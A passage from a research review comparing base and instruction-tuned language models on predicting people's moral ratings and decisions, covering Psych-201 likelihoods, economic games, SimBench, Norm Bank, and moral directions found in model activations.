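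If the model was a base model, it reached a correlation of 0.99 with people's average ratings of the 30 original sentences without any tuning, as high as GPT-4o-mini's. The prompt included some rated examples, which would have shown the model the scale and how to answer. But a few examples can't teach a model that returning a briefcase is good and shaming an elder is bad, so it must have learned that in pretraining.

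The 0.99 supports little more than that, because the two-number rater does as well on this list.

The prompt seems to have mattered a lot. Hu and colleagues' benchmark measures how closely a model predicts the distribution of people's answers to a question. A perfect match scores 100, and giving every option the same probability scores 0. Their prompts contained no examples, and the Llama 3.1 70B base model scored 1.21. Their questions were harder and more varied than the 30 sentences, and their score is stricter than r. Still, the 1.21 alone would suggest that the base model had learned almost nothing about how people answer.

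### Predicting each participant's answers

The largest comparison of base and tuned models uses a different measure. Binz and colleagues invited researchers to contribute data from behavioral experiments and assembled it into a collection called Psych-201. It contains 25.9 million answers from 208,021 participants, about 3.5 times as many participants as Psych-101, the collection used to train Centaur. Each record is a transcript of one participant's whole session, with the instructions, questions and answers in order.

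At each answer, the researchers recorded how much probability the model had given to what the participant actually did. The negative log-likelihood averages this over all N answers:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p(a_n \mid \text{transcript before } a_n)$$

Lower scores are better. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B had the best score, 1.557, which means it typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 21% (e^(-1.557)).

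The researchers tested base and tuned models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families on participants they had set aside for testing. Tuned models did worse in almost every direct comparison, though the differences were small. The average effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions, 0.14 for models tuned to reason and 0.07 for models extended to handle images. If scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random answer scored worse under the tuned model than another random answer did under the base model about 53% of the time.

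The gap between base and instruction-tuned Qwen models has also grown, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models improved over the same generations, so the growing gap doesn't mean pretraining got worse at capturing human behavior. The main results use plain transcripts, but the unfamiliar format doesn't explain why tuned models did worse, because adding the chat format they are normally used with made their predictions even less accurate.

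The gap appeared in every domain, including moral judgment, though its size varied between domains and models. It was largest for reasoning and for psycholinguistics, which studies how people process language. Only two of the studies that Psych-201 adds to the older collection count as moral judgment: the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars, and Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas about inaction and the word "no". Both ask people to choose between options rather than rate how wrong an act is. Tuned models can also be expected to do badly on Cheung and colleagues' data, because the chatbots in that study leaned toward "no" more than people did. The moral part of the comparison is therefore only indirect evidence about ratings of vignettes.

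### A better likelihood with a lower correlation

One model can score higher than another on likelihood but lower on correlation. Suppose people judge four acts as wrong or not wrong, and two models estimate the probability that a person will call each act wrong.

| Act | People who say "wrong" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 99% |
| 2 | 70% | 75% | 95% |
| 3 | 30% | 35% | 5% |
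| 4 | 10% | 40% | 1% |
| Correlation with people's shares | | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Average NLL | | 0.56 | 0.70 |

If a share h of people say "wrong" and the model gives this answer a probability of p, the NLL for the act is

$$-\left[h\ln p + (1-h)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

Model B puts the acts in the same order as people do, while Model A reverses two pairs, so Model B has the higher correlation. But Model B is far too confident. One person in ten says that the first act isn't wrong, and Model B gave that answer a probability of only 1%. Its average NLL is slightly worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every answer a probability of 50%.

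Excess confidence is easy to fix. Raising Model B's temperature to 2 lowers its 99% to 91% and its 95% to 81%. Its NLL falls to 0.49, better than Model A's and close to the 0.47 that a model with exactly the right probabilities would get. Its correlation rises to 0.98.

If Binz and colleagues' tuned models were like Model B, their poor likelihoods would be little evidence of what tuning does to moral knowledge. The researchers checked for this by measuring accuracy, which is how often a model's most probable answer matched the participant's. Confidence alone doesn't affect accuracy. In the example, both models favor the majority's answer for every act, so they are equally accurate. On the experiments with a fixed set of options, the tuned models were less accurate than the base models, so tuning must have changed some of their favored answers too. The check doesn't show how much of the gap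 in likelihood is due to excess confidence. Refitting each model's temperature before scoring it would separate the two causes.

### How tuning narrows a model's answers

Excess confidence is a likely result of the way developers tune models. Pretraining rewards a model for giving some probability to every continuation that people write. If 55% of writers condemn an act and 45% defend it, the best prediction is 55% and 45%. Tuning with a reward favors whichever answer scores higher. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the ideal result of such tuning:

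$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y (not a correlation), and β is larger when the developer lets the model move further from the base version. A small majority among graders can lead the model to give the same answer almost every time. Suppose condemning the act earns 0.1 more reward than defending it, perhaps because slightly more graders preferred that answer. With β at 20, the model's probability of condemning the act rises from 55% to 90%. With β at 50, it exceeds 99%.

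Dierking and colleagues tuned three models toward one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question, including questions about work and family, which were absent from the training data. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the opposing side when told to. They failed mostly because they could no longer tell which answer fitted the opposing view, and refusals accounted for only a small share of the failures. Further training on just that recognition task restored much of the lost ability.

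The experiment used deliberately one-sided training, so it doesn't measure the loss in commercial chatbots, which developers tune for many goals at once. It offers one explanation for why personas restored so little variety when Park and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 about pushing a man onto the tracks. But tuning can't be the only reason personas have so little effect, because when Binz and colleagues added details such as each participant's age, nationality and education to the transcripts, predictions hardly changed for base or tuned models.

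### Repeated games and single decisions

Base models can also do much better than tuned models when researchers score them by correlation (r), which narrow answers affect less. Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models with their tuned versions on 10,050 decisions that people made in repeated economic games. People bargained over money, decided whether to trust a seller, negotiated a price, or chose whether to cooperate over ten rounds. For each game, the researchers correlated a model's predicted probability of a choice with whether people made that choice, coded as 1 or 0. The base model had the higher correlation in 213 comparisons and the tuned model in 22.

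The margins were often large. In negotiation, the median difference in r between the versions was 0.35 for the smallest models and 0.43 for the largest. The prompt format doesn't explain the advantage, since base models still predicted better by about 5 to 1 when both versions received plain text, and also when both received the tuned version's chat format. Only 235 of a possible 480 comparisons counted, because the researchers excluded pairs in which either model gave too little probability to valid answers or neither predicted people's choices well. The result therefore applies to base models that could handle the format, although it held up when the researchers made these rules stricter or looser.

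Tuned models predicted people's choices better when there was no history to follow. For games played only once, their predictions correlated more strongly with people's choices in 57 comparisons, and base models' did in 14. For choices between two lotteries, the split was 62 to 28. Shapira and colleagues think tuning shifts predictions toward what people are supposed to do, which helps when people behave as theory recommends and hurts when they bluff, retaliate or hold a grudge. Consistent with this, tuned models' predictions for the one-shot games were closer than base models' to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing course alone. People's choices also correlated with the equilibrium, at 0.62.

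The tasks also differed in how predictions were scored, which complicates the comparison. In repeated games, the researchers predicted individual decisions, because each person's game had a different history. In one-shot games and lotteries, they predicted the share of people who made each choice. The first rounds of the repeated games help separate the effect of history from the effect of scoring, because they have no history but still involve individual decisions. Tuned models won those rounds by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, though only the bargaining result is clearly more than chance. From the second round on, base models won by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8 in the same three games. The absence of history therefore seems to matter apart from the change in scoring.

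### Whether simple vignettes resemble single decisions

Tuned models might also do better at rating simple vignettes, though this is only an inference. A vignette has no earlier rounds, and researchers usually compare ratings with an average. Another reason is that a moral rating reports what someone approves of, which Shapira and colleagues distinguish from what people do. If tuning pushes models toward what people approve of, it should harm predictions of moral ratings less than predictions of behavior.

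Hu and colleagues provide a broader test. They compared 13 base models with their tuned versions on questions from 20 datasets, including the Moral Machine, and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed. Their measure of disagreement is normalized entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

where p_k is the share of people who chose option k out of K options. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when every option is equally popular. Tuning raised the benchmark score by up to 40 points on questions with strong agreement. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss beyond that. The correlation between disagreement and benefit was -0.94, though this comes from averages over groups of questions, which hide the variation between individual questions.

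For a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 means a split of about 76% to 24%. The 83% who rejected pushing the man in Many Labs 2 are on the side where tuning should help. Ratings are harder to place, because people can agree that an act is wrong and still choose different numbers. With a standard deviation of σ on a nine-point scale, the normalized entropy can't exceed

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left[2\pi e\left(\sigma^2+\tfrac{1}{12}\right)\right]}{\ln 9}$$

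The limit is 0.51 for setting fire to a community hall at night (σ = 0.68), so tuning should help. It is 0.88 for closing the elevator on a neighbor (σ = 1.64), so tuning may or may not help there, even though hardly anyone would call that act morally difficult. Whether a vignette counts as a consensus case depends on whether the model has to predict the verdict or the exact number.

Hu and colleagues' results also depend on how they questioned each version. They read base models' answers from token probabilities, but asked tuned models to state what percentage of people would choose each option. When they used token probabilities for tuned models too, the models did much worse, often scoring far below zero. This helps explain why their larger tuned models outperformed the base versions overall, while Binz and colleagues' tuned models did worse than the base versions. Llama 3.1 70B, for example,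 scored 1.21 as a base model using token probabilities and 16.56 after tuning using stated percentages. A tuned model can apparently describe a range of opinion that the probabilities of its own answers don't reproduce.

The base models' advantage on divisive questions also may not reflect knowledge. A model that spreads its probability almost evenly across the answers will be close to people whenever people are evenly divided, even if it cannot interpret the question. Many of the base models had overall scores not far from 0, which is what such a model would get.

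A result from Cheung and colleagues goes against this inference. Their moral dilemmas were single decisions with no history, yet the chatbot version of Llama showed biases that the base version did not. The comparison with one-shot games is therefore most plausible for acts that nearly everyone condemns or admires, and much weaker for dilemmas. It remains a guess for ordinary misdeeds such as closing the elevator door.

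### Asking directly and searching for coherent answers

Tuned models judge moral claims more accurately than base models when researchers simply ask them. Alizadeh and colleagues used 2,024 true-or-false claims from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments. A typical claim is that it's polite to quit a job with no notice. The chat versions of two Llama 3.1 models were right about 8 percentage points more often than the base versions. The chat versions of Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B had smaller advantages. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B barely beat chance, while the 70B version was right about 75% of the time.

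The researchers' search for labels that predict one another uses a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which never asks a base model about one claim in isolation. It starts by giving a few claims random labels of true or false. It then picks another claim, or returns to an earlier one, proposes a label and checks whether the whole set now fits together better. The score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labeled claims}) - \text{penalty for contradictions}$$

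where x_i is a claim and y_i its current label. If the set already labels "It's rude to leave a job without warning" as true, a base model should find "false" a more likely label for the claim about politeness. The method keeps a change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, so that the search doesn't get stuck on a poor set of labels. Over many steps, the random labels give way to ones that predict each other well, which is how all four base models reached at least 81% agreement with the human labels.

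The result fits the internal evidence in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* that tuning rearranges moral structure already present in base models.

The method worked better for some kinds of judgment than others. On everyday moral judgments from a second benchmark, ETHICS, it raised accuracy from 65% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% for Mistral. On judgments of which of two experiences was more pleasant, it raised Llama's accuracy only from 52% to 60%. Perhaps everyday right and wrong is a more prominent pattern than pleasantness in the text base models learn from.

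The 81% doesn't show that base models encode more about morality than their chat versions, because Alizadeh and colleagues didn't run the search on the chat versions, which might have improved too. They did give the chat versions many human-labeled examples, which helped only slightly. The human labels may also have been in the pretraining text, since Norm Bank draws on datasets published in 2020 and 2021. And because the labels are only true or false, they can't be used to test whether a base model can predict how wrong people think an act is.

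### Three kinds of prediction

The studies seem to disagree about which version is closer to people, but they set different tasks.

| Task | What the model must predict | Version that does better |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a Psych-201 transcript | Each answer of one participant | Base |
| Predict a move in a repeated game | One person's next decision | Base |
| Predict a one-shot game or lottery choice | The share of people choosing each option | Tuned |
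| Predict answers to the *SimBench* questions | The full distribution of answers | Tuned if people mostly agree, base if they don't |
| Say whether a moral claim is true | The crowd's label | Tuned, if asked directly |

A model predicts individual answers better if it allows for disagreement between people and picks up a person's habits from their earlier answers. Matching average ratings depends mostly on putting the cases in the right order, so a model can do well even if it would give the majority's answer every time. To answer on request, a model must also treat the text as a question, which is one of the things it learns from tuning.

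Base models outperform tuned models most clearly when they can continue a record of someone's earlier behavior, as in Psych-201 transcripts and in repeated games after the first round. A model that has seen a participant avoid the ends of a scale 20 times can expect the same on the next question. If this is the main reason for the base models' advantage, the advantage should be small or absent for the first answer in each Psych-201 transcript. Other researchers could check this, since Binz and colleagues have released the data.

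Rating a vignette with a few examples in the prompt falls somewhere between these tasks. The examples give the model a short record to continue, but the record usually doesn't come from the person whose rating the model has to predict, and the target is an average. Given current evidence, a base model with a good prompt could plausibly match a tuned model's correlation with human norms and predict individual ratings better.

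The missing comparison of base and tuned models would be fairly easy to run. Meta has released both versions of Llama 3.1 70B, and Strimling and colleagues' 555 everyday situations include many middling cases. Researchers could give both versions the same rated examples, take probability-weighted average ratings, and report r and the mean absolute error before and after recalibration. They could then score the same probabilities against individual participants' ratings to see whether the version that better matches the averages also better predicts individual ratings.

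## Moral ratings read from the internal activations of base models

A base model may have learned how bad people think an act is and still give a poor answer when asked to rate it. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) asked BERT, an early Google model that learned to fill in missing words, to complete the sentence "Harming strangers is a … behavior." Its most likely words included "common", "dangerous", "normal" and "natural". But when they computed a moral score from the internal activations of a version of BERT, harming strangers scored at the bottom of the scale, level with killing people.

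A model processes text in a series of layers, and after each layer its activations for each token are a long list of numbers. If the model processes text from left to right, researchers usually take the last token's list, because only that list can reflect the whole sentence.

### Finding a moral direction

The simplest method needs two sets of sentences, one about good acts and one about bad acts. Let x be the activation for a sentence at some layer. The researcher averages the activations of the good acts, subtracts the average for the bad acts, and divides the result by its length:

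$$d = \frac{1}{n_{\text{good}}}\sum_{\text{good}} x_i - \frac{1}{n_{\text{bad}}}\sum_{\text{bad}} x_j, \qquad \hat{d} = \frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

This gives the moral direction. The score of a new sentence is its activation projection, which shows how far the sentence lies along that direction:

$$p = \hat{d}\cdot x$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two good acts have activations (3, 6) and (5, 4), and two bad acts have (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so their difference, d, is (3, 4). Dividing d by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new sentence about returning a lost wallet has the activation (4, 4), so it scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6. A sentence about closing an elevator on a neighbor has the activation (2, 1) and scores 2.0. The good acts average 6.4 and the bad ones 1.4.

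These scores have no natural unit. This doesn't affect Pearson's r, but a researcher would have to convert the scores to the human scale before testing absolute agreement.

The method also uses very little human judgment. The researcher only sorts some sentences into good and bad, without specifying, for example, that murder is worse than lying. If the projections of new sentences still follow how good or bad people rate them, the differences in degree must come from the model.

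### The first moral direction, in BERT

Schramowski and colleagues found their direction slightly differently. They used 64 verbs: 24 positive ones such as "thank", 24 negative ones such as "slander", and 16 others, including "eat", "travel" and "lie". They put each verb into ten questions, such as "Should I lie?", and averaged the activations for each verb. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the 64 averages varied most, which accounted for 26% of the variation. The analysis used no labels for which verbs were good or bad, but most of the verbs came from the two extremes, so it was most likely to pick out the contrast between good and bad.

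The researchers asked 29 students in Germany and 234 online participants from ten countries 117 yes-or-no questions, such as "Should I kill time?" They then compared the scores with the share of people who answered yes to each question. The correlation was 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online participants.

| Act | BERT's score | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting my guests | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
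| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Killing people | -1.0 | -1.0 | -0.8 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | -0.2 | -0.7 | -0.6 |
| Eating meat | -0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The score differs between "killing time" and "killing people", so it reflects more than the verb. It also correctly identified the better statement in 84% of 966 pairs of similar statements from the ETHICS benchmark. One pair contrasts shooting at a paper target with shooting at a person.

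Most of the correlation again seems to come from the gap between good and bad acts. Across the 26 acts whose scores the paper prints, the correlation with the students' answers is 0.90, but it is only 0.39 among the 15 acts that most students rejected and -0.15 among the ten that most accepted. These figures are rough because the printed acts are a small selection and their scores are rounded. The human data also capture fine distinctions less well than ratings would, because the share of yes answers shows how many people approve of an act, not how strongly they approve.

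The choice of verbs mattered too. Starting from three random sets of common verbs gave correlations of 0.64, 0.60 and -0.01. Moral content is apparently prominent enough in BERT that a random set of verbs will sometimes capture it.

Pretraining may not explain all of this, because the activations came from SBERT, a version of BERT that other researchers had trained further so that sentences with similar meanings would have similar activations. BERT itself was trained on books and English Wikipedia, and nobody had tuned it to please human raters. SBERT's further training didn't involve moral approval either, but it may have made the moral direction easier to find. Schramowski and colleagues also put the questions directly to GPT-3, with answers to "Should I kill?" and "Should I love?" as examples. Its answers matched the majority's 86% of the time, so direct questions can also produce moral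 verdicts from an early model.

### Layer by layer in newer models

Cho and colleagues computed the difference between the average activations for good and bad acts in nine tuned models, starting from 48 acts of each kind. Most of the published examples are extreme, such as hiding a child from soldiers for over a year or engineering a virus to attack one ethnic group.

To check the direction, they projected the 464 scenarios from Dillion and colleagues' study onto it at every layer. The projections correlated significantly with the human averages. However, the paper shows the correlations only in a plot that averages over the models, and with 464 scenarios, a correlation of about 0.15 would pass its significance threshold (p < 0.001). The result shows that the direction is related to people's ratings, but it doesn't establish a correlation close to the 0.95 for GPT-3.5's written ratings.

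The paper's 68 sentences about 17 acts, written with varying amounts of bad grammar, give clearer figures for each layer. The table shows the share of variation in the projections that depends on whether an act is good, neutral or bad, after setting aside variation due to grammar. The shares come from the paper's published test statistics.

| Depth in the model | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral Small 24B |
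|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Halfway | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Three quarters | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Last layer | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Early layers hardly separate good acts from bad ones along this direction, but later layers separate them well. Another table in the paper gives different values for some of the same layers, so the general rise is more reliable than any single figure. Most of the 17 acts are plainly good or bad, so these shares provide little evidence about finer distinctions.

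### Comparing base and tuned versions

Because base models handle rating scales poorly, Cho and colleagues compared base and tuned versions only through their activations. They compared how much moral goodness overlapped with two other kinds of goodness, correct grammar and high price, in each version. They found a direction for each kind and correlated sentences' projections onto it with the same sentences' projections onto the moral direction. They didn't report how well each version's projections matched human ratings.

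In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the overlap did not differ significantly before and after tuning. In Gemma 2 9B, the correlations differed by 0.15 for grammar and 0.58 for price at the layers that the paper reports. In Mistral Small, they differed by 1.07 for grammar and 1.31 for price. A difference greater than 1 means that the correlation between the kinds of goodness was positive in one version of the model and negative in the other. The paper's discussion describes the overlap as equal with and without tuning, which fits only the Qwen results.

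The comparison shows that pretraining alone can produce some overlap and that tuning can change it a great deal. It doesn't show which version's activations are closer to people's moral ratings. Projecting the 464 scenarios onto each base model's moral direction would have tested that with little extra work, but no one seems to have published the result.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* covers more base models, comparing seven of them (7 to 70 billion parameters) with their tuned versions. The researchers expanded Clifford and colleagues' vignettes to about 200 scenarios for each of five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each value, they found a direction in the models' activations that separates violations of that value from breaches of social convention. They then projected Reddit posts onto these directions. People had labeled the posts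 by moral value, but the models were not shown the labels.

In every base model, all five directions separated posts about the value from comparison posts. The separation, measured as the average distance that one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of the same width, a post about the value would outscore a comparison post between 55% and 69% of the time. The separation is modest, and these figures somewhat overstate it because they come from the best layer in each case.

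The effect of tuning on the separation varied by model. The separation grew by 0.35 for care in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral 7B, but shrank by 0.09 to 0.34 for all five values in Qwen2.5 7B. It changed little in Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers compared the models at the layer that was best for the base model, so part of any decrease could come from the separation moving to another layer. The result is good evidence that pretraining teaches models to distinguish kinds of moral concern. It is only indirect evidence about ratings, since a model could represent that a post concerns loyalty without representing how disloyal people would find the behavior.

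Liga and colleagues compared where moral judgments arise in base and tuned models. In their test, which copies an attention head's output from the better phrase of a pair into the worse one, the change in the model's answer is that head's effect. To compare heads fairly across pairs, they divided each effect by the total for the pair:

$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'}|e_{ih'}|}$$

where e_ih is the effect of head h on pair i. Averaging the shares over 73 moral pairs gives a profile of which heads matter most in a model.

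The profiles of the base and tuned models correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 across the seven pairs. Tuning changed the size of the effects more than their location. Their total size fell by 13% to 48% in the four smallest models and changed by at most 20%, in either direction, in the three larger ones. Both versions received the same plain text, so differences in prompt format can't explain the changes.

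One would expect high correlations here because tuning starts from the base model's weights and may leave most of its components functioning in much the same way on any task. The same correlation for non-moral judgments would be a useful comparison. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that tuning builds a new mechanism for moral judgment. It doesn't show how closely either version's judgments match human ratings, because the human annotators mainly judged which phrase in a pair was better.

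### Moral, or merely good

A direction that separates heroism from atrocity could reflect something simpler than morality, such as how pleasant a sentence is. Cho and colleagues found that projections onto their moral direction did not correlate with the size of animals, the temperature of American states or the wetness of weather. This rules out a direction that tracks every scale, but it is a weak test for pleasantness because, for example, large animals are no better or worse than small ones.

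The good acts in the sentences include forgiving the drunk driver who killed one's brother and adopting children whose parents have died. A model that counted pleasant words would do badly on these, yet the projections separated good acts from bad ones well. At the layer of Qwen2.5 7B where the moral and grammar directions overlapped most, the moral projections depended little on grammar, while the grammar projections depended on morality. The overlap therefore seems to distort the grammar scores more than the moral ones.

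The attention heads provide stronger evidence for the objection. Liga and colleagues took the ten heads in each model with the clearest effect on moral answers and tested them on new pairs, some differing morally and others in prudence, manners, workmanship or quality of reasoning. The heads' share of the effect was the same for both kinds of pair (a ratio of 1.00) when the prompt ended in "morally", and slightly smaller for moral pairs (0.90) when it didn't. Without that word, their share was just as large for phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is being judged. These heads seem to be used for evaluation in general.

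But the models do represent which kind of standard applies. When prompted for the kind of standard a phrase involved, each model preferred the annotators' answer for 81% to 92% of phrases. This fits the finding in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* that moral violations are separable from breaches of convention. A model can represent a theft and a rude remark as different kinds of wrong while using the same heads to judge both.

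A direction for general goodness may be good enough for a psychologist who only wants to predict ratings. It would fail when how moral an act is doesn't match how pleasant it is, as when a surgeon amputates a leg to save a patient or friends enjoy a dinner bought with stolen money. A list of such cases would be a much better test than more examples of heroes and villains.

### The word "morally"

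A component that seems to respond to moral content may also respond to a word in the prompt. Liga and colleagues found a clear example in Llama 3.2 1B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into many features, and picked 91 features that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. The moral prompts ended in "morally" and the neutral ones in words such as "typically", so they then swapped the endings.

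| Prompt | Average strength of the 91 features |
|---|---|
| Moral phrase ending in "morally" | 0.150 |
| Moral phrase ending in "typically" | 0.007 |
| Neutral phrase ending in "morally" | 0.096 |
| Neutral phrase with its own ending | 0.001 |

The features mostly detect the word "morally", but a researcher who used only the original prompts could easily have reported that they represent moral content.

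The attention heads pass this test, because without the word "morally" they still carried four to five times the share of ten randomly chosen heads. Cue words also probably don't explain the correlations with human ratings, since a cue that appears with every item can't explain why some items score higher than others. When Schramowski and colleagues removed the question "Should I…?" and gave the model only the action, the correlation with people's answers rose slightly.

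### Whether the model uses the information

A researcher may be able to read something from a model's activations that has no influence on its answers. To find out, one can change the activations along the moral direction and see whether the answers change. Cho and colleagues used the formula

$$x' = x - \alpha\,(\hat{d}\cdot x)\,\hat{d}$$

Setting α = 1 removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction, and setting α = 2 reverses it. In the two-dimensional example, the sentence about the wallet has the activation (4, 4) and a score of 5.6. Removing the part along the direction leaves (0.64, -0.48), which scores 0. Reversing it gives (-2.72, -4.96), which scores -5.6. Reversal also changes the score of the sentence about the elevator from 2.0 to -2.0, so the good act now scores below the bad one.

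Removing the moral direction didn't give reliable results, so the researchers reversed it instead. In the tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B, reversing it in the middle layers lowered the correlation between the model's written ratings and human norms from 0.92 to 0.68. The reversal had no consistent effect on ratings of animal size and the other control qualities, so it hadn't broken the model in general. The direction does influence moral ratings, but if they depended on it alone, reversing it should have produced a strongly negative correlation. The remaining correlation of 0.68 and the unreliable results from removal both suggest that the model also uses moral information stored elsewhere, or recovers it in later layers.

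These tests used tuned models, but other evidence includes base models. When Liga and colleagues removed the output of the ten heads, the models' preference for the better phrase fell by a fifth to a quarter. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. Information about the kind of standard is easy to read but has little influence. Removing the direction for moral words, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, lowered the preference by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested.

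*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* added to the activations instead of removing from them. Shifting a model's activations along the direction for a value raised its endorsement of that value on a questionnaire, and shifting them the opposite way lowered it, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and value. The same relative shift moved the answers of tuned Mistral 7B about 20 times as far as those of its base model, and the answers of tuned Llama 3.1 8B about 3.5 times as far. But in the Qwen models, the base versions responded two to four times as strongly as the tuned ones.

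The Mistral result may mean that the base model contains moral information but makes little use of it when answering a questionnaire. It could also mean that the model didn't treat the questionnaire as something to answer. Repeating the test with a few answered questions in the prompt would help separate the two explanations.
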